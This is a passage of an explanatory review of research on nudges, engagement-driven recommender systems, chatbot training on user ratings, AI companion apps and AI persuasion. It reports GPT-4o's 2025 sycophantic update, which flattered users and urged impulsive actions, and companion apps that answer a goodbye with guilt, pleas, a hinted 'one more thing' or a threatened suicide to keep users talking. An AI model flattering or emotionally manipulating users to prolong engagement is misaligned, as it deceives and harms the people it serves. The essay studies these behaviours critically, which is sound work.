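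Conti and colleagues propose that nudges suit the first kind of problem better. In Hu and colleagues' review, average effects were larger for environmental behaviour (0.45) and food (0.33) than for health (0.17, not clearly different from zero), which often depends on repeated effort, such as exercising or taking medicine. But the differences between these areas were not statistically reliable either. The proposal is plausible but untested, because nobody has yet sorted the trials by whether the behaviour needs repeating.

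Some effects do outlast the nudge. Home energy reports, which typically compare a household's energy use with its neighbours', continue to reduce consumption after they stop arriving. According to Conti and colleagues, the effect shrinks by 10 to 20% a year. At that rate, between a third and three-fifths of it would remain after five years. People may have got into the habit of turning off the lights, but the effect could also last without any habit if they had bought a more efficient fridge.

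### Telling people about the nudge

The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". To test this, researchers give two groups the same nudge and tell only one of them about it. In a 2018 laboratory study by Bruns and colleagues, for example, participants could donate to an environmental cause using a form with a default amount already filled in. The default still worked on participants who read a note about its purpose, its likely influence, or both.

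Bruns and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis covers 23 publications of this kind, with 15,855 participants. Across 55 results on behaviour, people who knew about the nudge followed it slightly more than those who did not (by 0.12 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23).

That increase is probably not real. Two corrections for publication bias moved it just below zero, while a third raised it to 0.40, so the corrections give little guidance. The 14 results from studies that registered their plans in advance averaged only 0.04. In several studies, the disclosure also included a request to help the researchers, which gave participants a separate reason to comply. Bruns and colleagues also found that disclosed and undisclosed nudges worked about equally well in studies that included a group with no nudge.

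The evidence against Bovens's claim is better than the evidence that disclosure helps, but it comes almost entirely from defaults, which account for 103 of the 117 results in the meta-analysis. Most of the studies also took place online, with little at stake. Two results came from field experiments on food choices in the Netherlands, with 589 and 1,090 people. The average effect of disclosure in these was 0.02 (interval −0.08 to 0.12), so it made little difference, though it may have slightly weakened the nudges. Hardly any studies have tested disclosure with nudges that seem to depend on going unnoticed, such as smaller plates.

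We also can't tell from these results how defaults work. Bruns and colleagues cite Michaelsen and Sunstein's argument that a notice may weaken inertia by making people think about the choice, and may also change whether they take the default as advice. If the notice made the advice clearer, the two effects could cancel out. Or people may read the notice and still do nothing, just as knowing about a craving does not make it go away.

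Disclosure did not noticeably change how people judged the nudge. Its average effect was 0.04 on favourable reactions, such as satisfaction with the choice or trust in whoever set the default, and 0.05 on unfavourable ones, such as feeling that their freedom was threatened, with neither reliably different from zero.

This seems to conflict with surveys in which people say they prefer nudges they can see. *American attitudes toward nudges* describes a study by Felsen, Castelo and Reiner (2013), *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, in which people preferred overt nudges to covert ones. Those who saw a nudge as more overt also thought the resulting decision was more authentically their own. But the surveys compare different kinds of influence, while most of the disclosure experiments add a notice of a sentence or two to the same default. People may care much more about whether an influence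 lets them think than about whether a notice comes with it. The notices also described a fixed nudge, which is easier to explain in a sentence than one that software keeps adjusting to each person.

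## Why behaviour is a poor guide to what users want

Software that learns from behaviour usually treats what people do as evidence of what they want. This often works, because people want and intend to do much of what they do. But an impulse can keep someone watching past the point where they would have chosen to stop, and the software counts the extra minutes as a success. Chatbots that learn from users' immediate ratings have a related problem, because people sometimes prefer flattering replies.

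### The assumption behind engagement

A video app records every video finished by the woman who scrolls at midnight, but it has no record of what she decided over dinner. Companies call measured use of a product *engagement*, which includes clicks, time spent, messages sent and return visits. They use this data to train *recommender systems*, the software that chooses what to show each person, and to judge whether a change to the product was an improvement. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

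Economists use the term *revealed preference* for inferring what people want from what they choose, and they have good reasons to trust this method. People may answer surveys to make a good impression, and their answers often fail to predict what they do. Someone who listens to jazz every evening probably likes it, even if they tell a researcher otherwise.

A recommender system predicts clicks, but its designers hope to identify preferences, a weakness described in *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023). PRIME theory suggests that clicks and preferences can differ because a cue can trigger an impulse without any evaluation. The app's record therefore shows only which motivation was strongest at midnight. The record also cannot show that a behaviour was unwanted, since people intend most of what they start out of habit. The woman might finish one video because she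 loves it and another because she was slow to swipe, and the app would record both in the same way.

### A user with two decision-makers

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the crisps, so the host refills the bowl, though the guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host means well in both cases, and the paper's model likewise assumes that the platform aims only to benefit its users. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading behaviour, not from pursuing advertising money.

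They call the two decision-makers system 1 and system 2 but do not rely on the psychology behind those names. The model needs only an impulse that can keep someone going before they have considered whether to stop, so it survives most of the criticism of dual-process theories. It works as follows:

1. A person consumes a series of items, such as videos. While they are still interested, each item is worth *v* on average to their considered self. It also costs them *W*, the value of spending that time elsewhere.
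2. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the considered self would still gain from more. Otherwise it is done, and further items are worth nothing to it.
3. There is also a probability *p* that the item appeals to impulse, in which case the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's *moreishness*.

On average, the considered self gains from 1/(1 − q) items. Impulse then carries the person through another p/(1 − p). This number can be less than one, because the impulse may fail at the first opportunity and let the person leave at once. Together these give

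average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net gain = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose q = 0.9, v = 2 and W = 1. Each of the first ten items then brings a net gain of 1, and each later item brings a net loss of 1. The first two rows of the table show the effect of making the content more moreish. In the third row, moreishness stays at 0.5, but the content holds the person's considered interest for longer.

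| Moreishness (p) | Lasting interest (q) | Worthwhile items | Items on impulse | Session length | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 11 | +9 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 0.944 | 18 | 1 | 19 | +17 |

If a platform's sessions grow from 11 items to 19, the platform cannot tell from their length whether its users' net gain has fallen from 9 to 1 or risen from 9 to 17.

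If the platform keeps increasing moreishness, the average session reaches 20 items when p is 10/11, or about 0.91. At that point, the loss from the ten items consumed on impulse equals the gain from the first ten. If p rises further, a far-sighted user would expect to lose from every visit and would stop visiting. Engagement would therefore rise steadily and then collapse, with the platform's heaviest users deleting their accounts.

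Moreishness can benefit the user, because content that appeals to impulse may also be better. Suppose an item's value rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p. The user then gains most when p is about 0.68, with sessions of about 12 items and a net gain of 14.7, compared with 10 if nothing appealed to impulse. But a platform that maximised engagement would raise p to about 0.95, where sessions would average between 29 and 30 items and the user would gain nothing.

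Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a good guide to what users want if no content strongly tempts people to keep consuming it and all content is about equally valuable. The second condition matters because engagement can mislead even when people aren't acting on impulse. For example, people spend more time on a long series of instructional videos than on one short video that answers their question, and they may deliberately watch the whole series.

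In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) find a similar gap in a model where people always choose the best option in front of them. Most users prefer popular items, and a few love niche ones. A platform gets the most engagement by showing everyone only popular items. If it starts by showing one item of each kind and then adapts to each person's choices, it loses about 1.2% of engagement in one version of the model, while users' average benefit rises by 51%. That gain depends on the extreme assumption that the rarer the fans of niche items are, the more each of them enjoys those items. If they make up 1% of users, a niche item is worth 99 to them, compared with 1 for a popular item. Still, the model shows that counting choices does not measure how much people care about what they chose.

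Platforms could learn more by asking people how they felt about a session. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but moreish. But platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks.

### What it costs users to correct the system

A user can also try to teach the system by skipping what they don't want. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) uses a model to work out when this is worth the effort. In the model, users decide deliberately whether to start an item, but impulse determines how long they stay with it. Tempting items hold everyone's attention for longer, but some users benefit more from the others.

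Suppose the woman is one of those users, and there are too few people like her to change what the system shows by default. Each time she skips a tempting video, she gives up a small reward now in return for better recommendations later. This pays only if the number of interactions she plans ahead is greater than

r(better) / (r(better) − r(tempting)),

where r is the reward she gets from each kind of video. If the better videos are worth 10 to her and the tempting ones 5, she has to think more than two interactions ahead. If the tempting ones are worth 9, she has to think more than ten ahead. She also loses less in the second case each time she gives in, but small losses add up over hundreds of videos.

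A button for showing disinterest can help, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. She can use it to show the system what she wants without having to refuse as many tempting videos. If the nuisance is set at 0.5 and tempting videos hold people twice as long as the others, the threshold in the second case falls from ten interactions to six.

Shirali assumes that users know which items reward them and that the system fully understands their strategy, so correcting a real system may be harder. Correcting it also requires users to plan when impulse is strongest. The woman has already lost track of her plan to be asleep by eleven, and she is probably not choosing each video for how it will affect the next ten.

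### How much use people would rather avoid

The models show that engagement can mislead, but not how often it does. To measure this for social media, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. They reported the results in *Digital Addiction* (2022) and restated them for policymakers in *Digital addiction* (2026). In 2020, participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

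Some participants could set their own daily limit for each app, starting the following day. The feature was optional, and 89% used it. Over 12 weeks, everyone offered the feature, on average, used the apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a difference of 16%. People were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. This is good evidence of a conflict between plans and impulses, because someone who had just lost interest in Instagram would have no reason to pay for help using it less.

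The researchers paid other participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. During the three paid weeks, use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group. Economists call this *habit formation*, meaning that using something now increases later use. In psychology, a habit is behaviour triggered by a cue, and this result does not show that a cue was triggering the use.

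Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that people would use social media 48 minutes a day less, a 31% reduction, if they had no self-control problems. In the worked example above, impulse accounts for 9% of a session when p is 0.5 and 47% when p is 0.9, so 31% would fall in between.

The 22-minute reduction is more direct evidence than the 48-minute estimate, which depends on the economic model. Neither figure is exact. Participants could set limits too loose to remove all their unwanted use, but the researchers also helped them choose limits, which probably made the feature more effective than it would be on an ordinary phone. All the participants had responded to Facebook advertisements, and the experiment took place before short videos became so common.

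Individuals also differed widely from the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. A system that treated all heavy use as unwanted would therefore also misjudge what many people want.

People can overuse a product and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the benefit from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion.

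One finding in the 2022 article suggests that the model of Kleinberg and colleagues is too optimistic. People seemed to be partly unaware of their self-control problems and to pay little attention to habit formation, whereas the considered self in the model foresees exactly how much impulse will make the user consume. At a moreishness of 0.95, sessions in the worked example would average 29 items and leave the user 9 worse off. A user who foresaw this would stay away, but one who expected to watch ten videos and leave would keep coming back, so the platform would not see the collapse in engagement that might have warned it of the problem.

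### Clicks compared with what people say they want

Milli and colleagues tested the assumption on Twitter. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw all of these tweets in random order and rated each one, including on whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

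Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm had chosen, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement was a marginally better guide than recency. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those selected by recency. They also found the algorithm's political selections much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations) and felt angrier after reading them (by 0.37).

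Both sets of tweets reflected whom the users followed, so a taste for following angry people cannot fully explain the difference. But the study compared the feeds at only one point in time, and rating 20 tweets in a row is not much like careful reflection. Some users might also claim to dislike political anger because they think that answer sounds better to a researcher.

The researchers picked the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see, to test what would happen if a platform relied on such answers. This selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore make their feeds less angry but give them a more one-sided view of politics. A platform might avoid this because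 it could look for civil posts from opponents among thousands, while the researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares people's broader values with their feeds on X, formerly Twitter. The researchers asked 715 American users how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others, and measured how strongly posts in their feeds expressed each one. The average correlation between users' own values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30, where 1 means the same order of priorities and −1 the reverse. The correlation with the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts was −0.15.

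The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a slight match for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason. Users tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats slightly conflicted with their values. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts they object to, the algorithm may show them more posts of that kind. This explanation is tentative because the data on individual engagement included only 961 actions by 149 people.

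It also suggests that automatic motivation is only part of the problem. Someone can write a carefully considered reply to a post they wish they had never seen, and the algorithm would still be wrong to treat that reply as a request for similar posts.

### Algorithms trained on hurried choices

If automatic behaviour is a worse guide to preferences, an algorithm trained on quick choices should make larger mistakes than one trained on slow choices. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) tested this with racial and gender bias. The researchers asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of strangers' recommendations. They had attached the strangers' names at random, so the race or gender a name suggested was unrelated to the film.

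To make some participants hurry, the experiment gave them five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds. The others had 15 minutes and a slower clock. Participants in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. Among those with more time, the difference was 1.4 points.

Agan and colleagues then trained one algorithm on each set of choices and had both rank films for the same people. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked recommendations from a person's own group 2.7 positions higher than the others, while the one trained on slower choices ranked them about one position higher.

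A second experiment, with 753 white men, gives weaker support. The algorithms again favoured the person's own group, by 3.3 positions when they used hurried choices and 1.9 when they used slower ones. But the men's own choices showed no clear bias in either condition, and the estimated bias was slightly smaller for those in a hurry. An algorithm can make a weak pattern more visible by averaging over many choices, but that does not explain why the algorithms were more biased when they used the hurried choices.

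The researchers also studied two Facebook algorithms. The News Feed learns largely from how people react to posts, while People You May Know suggests new friends. Users said they gave more thought to adding friends than to interacting with posts. Among 662 American users, the News Feed placed posts by friends of the user's own race 1.2 positions higher than other posts the user had rated equally. In India, the researchers found a similar gap of 1.1 positions between Hindus and Muslims. They found no clear bias in friend suggestions in either country.

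This pattern fits the theory, but the two algorithms differ in many other ways. Users also answered different questions, rating how much they wanted to see each post but how familiar each suggested friend was. The film experiment is better evidence that hurry matters, while the Facebook results show that a widely used feed can favour some posts over others that users say they want just as much.

Agan and colleagues suggest giving less weight to more automatic behaviour. The evidence on replies shows a limit to this approach. Commenting usually takes more thought than letting a video play, but it can be a worse sign of what someone wants to see.

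### Chatbots trained on quick ratings

Chatbot companies can ask users for their opinions directly. They often have people compare two replies, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and then train the model to produce more of what people preferred. Rating a reply is more deliberate than scrolling, because users have to stop and judge. But they usually do so just after reading, before they have acted on the advice or checked whether it was right. A reply that agrees with them may then seem better than one that corrects them.

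In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to flatter and agree. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

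The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings were probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI thought several changes might have combined to produce the effect.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI had tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. The user test relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the training, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please people in the moment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term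 feedback.

Researchers disagree about how much of language models' flattery comes from people's ratings. *Position* (2026), which argues for training these models to support users' well-being, treats flattery as a predictable result of rewarding short-term approval. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) supports a more limited claim. In the three collections of human ratings it examines, the replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, the difference varied in size between collections, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

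So training on ratings probably won't always teach a model to flatter people. A small average preference for flattery can still matter, because training rewards whatever raises the score, and the model may learn to agree when it shouldn't. The same paper cites work by Cheng and colleagues showing that people can prefer and trust flattering advice about their relationships. Someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to a friend may be glad to hear yes and rate the reply highly, even if the friendship mattered to them.

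Not all users object to flattery from AI. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns about it in about 9.5% of the discussions it examined, including worries that ChatGPT would support harmful ideas. Other users valued the reassurance and saw it as a form of therapy. Their approval may be considered and sincere, so a high rating for a comforting reply is not always a mistake.

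After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help when bad advice has visible results, since a person who left their job on a chatbot's encouragement might rate the conversation differently a month later. It would help less when users never discover the mistake. A writer whose chatbot calls a weak novel brilliant may stay satisfied for years, especially if they never show the novel to anyone else.

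## What changes when an AI system adapts the nudge to the user

With an *adaptive nudge*, software chooses the person, the moment and the message, and keeps adjusting these choices to what the person does. Experiments show that timed messages can keep people in a conversation or get them to walk, at least for a few minutes. There is much less evidence that tailoring a message to an individual makes it more effective. Chatbots also change people's minds by giving them information.

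### How software adapts a nudge

For the woman who scrolls at midnight, a fixed nudge might turn her phone's screen grey at eleven every night. Adaptive software might turn it grey at different times, or send her a message instead, and record when she put the phone down. If she responded best to a message at twenty to eleven, the software would send that more often, and if she began to ignore it, try something else. Many systems do this with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. The score could be hours of sleep, but it could equally be minutes spent in an app.

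In a 2017 article of that title, the legal scholar Karen Yeung called nudges that adapt to the user "hypernudges". A cafeteria designer arranges the food once, for everybody. Yeung argued that software is far more powerful because it can keep rearranging the options for each person. It can also use what it learns from one person to change what it shows to others.

Learning from other people matters because each person supplies so little data. Suppose the software messages the woman on 20 randomly chosen nights and not on another 20. She is asleep by eleven on eight of the nights with a message and five of the nights without one. The message seems to help, but a difference of three nights could easily be chance, and her life may change before the software has enough data to be sure. Designers therefore usually combine data from many users, which makes the result less personal than it appears.

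A language model can also write the message. Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning*, describe a system that encourages people to save energy at home. It works as follows:

1. A web dashboard records the user's clicks and hesitations, the time of day, the energy their appliances use, and their facial expressions.
2. A language model uses these signals to classify the user as intuitive or analytical, as more or less attentive, and by how close they are to changing their behaviour.
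3. The model picks one of 23 strategies, such as reminding the user of consequences or helping them compare options.
4. It writes a short message that mentions the user's own consumption, and adjusts the font size, colours and charts. Its instructions tell it not to manipulate or discriminate.
5. The user sees the message with an explanation of why it appeared, and can give it a thumbs up or down. The system takes these ratings into account when it next chooses a strategy.

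Fifteen people tried the system for 20 to 30 minutes each and rated its nudges 4.73 out of 5 on average. The trial had no comparison group and did not measure whether anyone saved energy. It produced only 15 complete runs, so the system had little chance to learn from anyone's ratings.

Nobody checked the classifications either. The model treats many clicks and a long hesitation over an appliance that uses a lot of power as signs of analytical thinking, but a confused person might do the same. It labelled 11 of the 15 people intuitive. A single activity often mixes automatic and deliberate processes, so such a label probably doesn't describe a person for even half an hour.

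### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Companion apps let users talk with an AI character that acts as a friend or partner. Suppose the woman is chatting with one at eleven and types that she is going to sleep. The app now has an unusually clear signal of what she intends, and a company that earns money from longer sessions has a reason to use it.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how often people say goodbye. They found a farewell in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and about 12% of those with Flourish, a well-being app. The share exceeded half in the longest conversations.

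They then tested six popular apps, holding 200 conversations on each. A language model played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. Two researchers judged whether each reply used an emotional tactic to keep the user talking. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies did, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The often-quoted 37% excludes the sixth app, Flourish, which never used such a tactic. With Flourish included, the share across all 1,200 replies was 31%.

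These replies came early in new conversations, when the apps had almost no information about the user. The apps timed them to the user's goodbye but hardly personalised them. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell where the tactics came from. Developers may have asked for them, or the models may have learned them in training, for instance if training rewarded engagement.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave either an ordinary farewell or one of five replies taken from the apps. People could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, among other things.

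| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint of something more to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

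All five tactics kept people talking longer. The most effective was Jessie's hint that there was one more thing to say before the person left. The average number of messages after it was about 16 times the number after an ordinary farewell, which De Freitas and colleagues describe as an increase of up to 14 times. This amounted to between three and four extra messages and less than a minute and a half of extra conversation.

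Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint. With the other tactics, people who felt angrier tended to send more messages but did not stay longer, perhaps because they wrote a quick complaint and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increases. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept talking after one of the tactics. In about 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied politely. One person, for example, offered to talk again after eight that evening, although Jessie had just described grabbing them by the arm.

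A third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the hint again. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15. It raised people's curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but did not make them expect to enjoy the conversation more.

The experiments have two weaknesses. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so many had no plan to leave that the hint could disrupt. The second weakness is that the ordinary farewell closed the conversation, while the other replies invited an answer. A plain question such as "Did you find this useful?" might have produced extra messages without any emotional pressure, but none of the experiments included one. The results show clearly that a reply can prolong a conversation, but not how much of the effect comes from emotion.

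The risk to companies depends on the tactic. Needy or coercive replies made people more inclined to abandon the app, complain about it to others and hold the company legally liable. The hint did not significantly increase any of these. In Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas says people are not very good at noticing that such a hint is manipulating them. When asked, they did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral reply, so they may miss it because they seldom consider the question during a conversation. According to Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), the team has since found that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intention to manipulate them. The evidence of risk to companies comes from ratings of an invented app, though, and people often keep using products they say they would leave.

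No other team seems to have repeated the experiments, but two studies found similar behaviour in real apps. In November 2025, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues told characters in five popular companion apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app (*Playing Games with My Heart*, 2026). Most responded with sadness or asked for a justification, and a character in Nomi begged the user not to go. However, the researchers sent each app only one such message, and asking why someone is cancelling is also ordinary customer service.

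*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. Some companions ended every message with another question. One woman considered deleting her app after an exam, but the companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. In the most extreme case, a companion threatened suicide when the user tried to break up. Another user had created that companion and based it on a mentally ill character in a book, so the threat may have come from the role as much as from any design to retain users. The sample is too small to show how common such experiences are.

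It is unclear whether the apps in the original audit have changed their farewells. Replika, the only one of them that Rauh and colleagues also tested, still asked why the user wanted to cancel their chats. Oregon has passed a law against chatbots simulating distress when a minor wants to end a conversation (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026).

### Prompts to walk

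Health researchers use similar timing to help people do what they already want to do. One of the best-studied examples is HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes its first trial, in which 37 adults used the app for six weeks. Each person chose five times of day, and at each one the app either sent a suggestion or did not, at random. It tailored suggestions to the person's circumstances and sent nothing if they were already walking. Because each person received suggestions at some times and not at others, the researchers could compare the same person's behaviour with and without one.

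*Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, the plan for a trial with heart patients, reports that a HeartSteps suggestion increased steps by 24% on average, but that the effect was not sustained. The 24% covers only the half hour after a suggestion to walk. Klasnja and colleagues, who ran the HeartSteps trial, reported in 2019 that this amounted to 59 extra steps. At the start of the study, a suggestion to walk had added 271 steps, roughly doubling the usual number. Since the average over six weeks was only 59, the effect must have shrunk to little or nothing before the end. In DIAMANTE, a six-week study that sent students motivational text messages, the effect on daily steps also faded.

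People may have grown tired of the messages, or the first ones may have benefited from novelty. Either way, the suggestions do not seem to have built a strong habit in six weeks. Changing the time of a prompt might make a habit less likely, because habits form when the same cue comes before the same action. A person who walks whenever the phone buzzes may learn to respond to the buzz, and stop walking when the prompts end. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a later trial in which HeartSteps randomises its prompts for a year, long enough to follow such changes.

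Reinforcement learning could in principle slow the decline by sending fewer prompts to people who are losing interest. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) gives early results from eight people who used a version of the app that learned when to send suggestions. Compared with a first week without suggestions, they took 125 more steps on average in the half hour after each of their chosen times. Individual results ranged from a gain of 243 steps to a loss of 38. The study had no comparison group, so we cannot tell whether the algorithm helped or people walked more because they had a new app.

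*NudgeRank* (2024) describes a much larger trial, in which an algorithm chose 1.12 million health messages over 12 weeks. People opened 13% of them. In a group of about 14,900 people, those who received messages averaged 3,088 steps a day and those who did not averaged 2,909, a difference of 6%. In a more active group of about 155,000, the difference was only 2%. Everyone seems to have walked less during the trial than at the start, so the messages probably slowed a decline rather than increasing activity. People who opened more messages also walked more, but this may only mean that active people are more interested in messages about exercise.

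Exercise apps with a language model have not yet been shown to increase activity more than apps without one. In a 2025 trial, Jörke and colleagues gave 54 people the Bloom exercise app either with or without a language-model coach. Both groups became more active over four weeks, with no significant difference between them, though the trial was too small to rule out a moderate one. People with the coach did come to enjoy exercise more and to believe more strongly that it was good for them. The coach may therefore have changed how people thought and felt about exercise before it changed how much they did.

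These benefits are modest, like the average effects of ordinary nudges. But someone who installs a walking app has usually decided to walk more, so a prompt can remind them of that plan when they could act on it. The companion's hint is equally well timed but works against what the person has just said they intend to do.

### Persuasion through information

Chatbots can also influence people by giving them information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had about 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about the issue before and after the conversation. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were about 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. The more factual claims a model made, the more it tended to change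 people's minds.

In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and a language model then argued against their specific evidence. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the change lasted for at least two months. This is hard to explain by impulse or habit, since the participants had to read counterarguments to a view they had just put into words.

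So AI influence does not work only through automatic motivation, though a message full of facts may not make people reflect. In the political experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, and few people can check a dozen claims during a short chat. Some participants may have weighed the evidence, while others may have been impressed by the amount of it.

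Facts alone do not always change what people do. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) asked 529 people to choose an instant coffee or a hotel from options that matched their stated preferences. A language model wrote an explanation for each recommendation. Adding plain facts about sustainability made people think better of the explanations but left their choices essentially unchanged. The share of sustainable choices was 69% when the model framed the same facts more persuasively and 67% when it appealed to what other people choose.

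These results are compatible with the political ones. An argument about taxation can give people a reason they had never considered, while most hotel guests already know that saving energy is good and may only need something that leads them to give it weight when they choose. The participants in this study may also have thought about their choice, since other people's choices can be a sensible reason for picking one of two similar hotels.

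### Whether personalisation adds anything

To measure what personalisation adds, researchers have to compare a tailored message with an equally good untailored one. Most of the studies above did not do this. In the *NudgeRank* trial, the comparison group received no messages. Jessie's replies were the same for everyone in a given group. In the hotel and coffee study, every group received recommendations that matched their preferences.

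Studies of political persuasion have compared tailored messages with generic ones and found little difference. In 2024, Hackenburg and Margetts tested messages written by GPT-4 on more than 8,000 participants, tailoring some to details such as age and politics. The tailored messages were no more persuasive on average than the generic ones. In the larger 2025 experiments, personalisation increased people's agreement by less than one percentage point.

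A smaller study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), seems more alarming. In it, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent would move towards its position were 81% higher than in debates between people. For example, if 30% of people would move after debating a person, about 44% would move after debating GPT-4 with this information. Without the information, GPT-4 did not clearly outperform people. This suggests that the information helped, but the 81% figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it includes any other advantages GPT-4 has as well as the effect of personalisation.

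All of these experiments tailored a message to a few facts about someone and tested it in one sitting. A companion app may remember months of conversation. One person Chen and Hiniker interviewed said that the more her companion learned about her, the more endearing she found it. Another felt that her companion cared about her because it brought up small details she had mentioned much earlier. These accounts suggest that memory can strengthen an attachment, but people who grow attached also talk more and so give the app more to remember. No experiment described here has separated these two effects, and the weak results from politics may be poor evidence about either.

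HeartSteps showed that a prompt can work at a moment the user has chosen. Researchers would have to test separately whether an algorithm chooses better moments, by comparing it with a fixed schedule that sends the same number of prompts. Neither the eight-person pilot nor the *NudgeRank* trial included this comparison.

Software that keeps revising its messages could become more effective even if personalisation adds nothing. In the experiment with Jessie, the hint of something more to say produced nearly four times as many messages as the plea not to leave. The hint was also the tactic that people were least likely to hold against a company using it. A company that tried all five tactics and counted the messages would soon choose the hint for everyone, without knowing anything about individual users.

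## Whether influence through automatic motivation wrongs the user

Influencing people through automatic motivation is not wrong merely because it does not involve deliberation. Much of this influence is harmless, and some of it is close to advice. It is much harder to defend when the designer does not care whether people have good reason to do what they are led to do, or when people cannot easily resist it. Software that keeps messages solely because they prolong a conversation is open to both objections.

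### The bypassing argument

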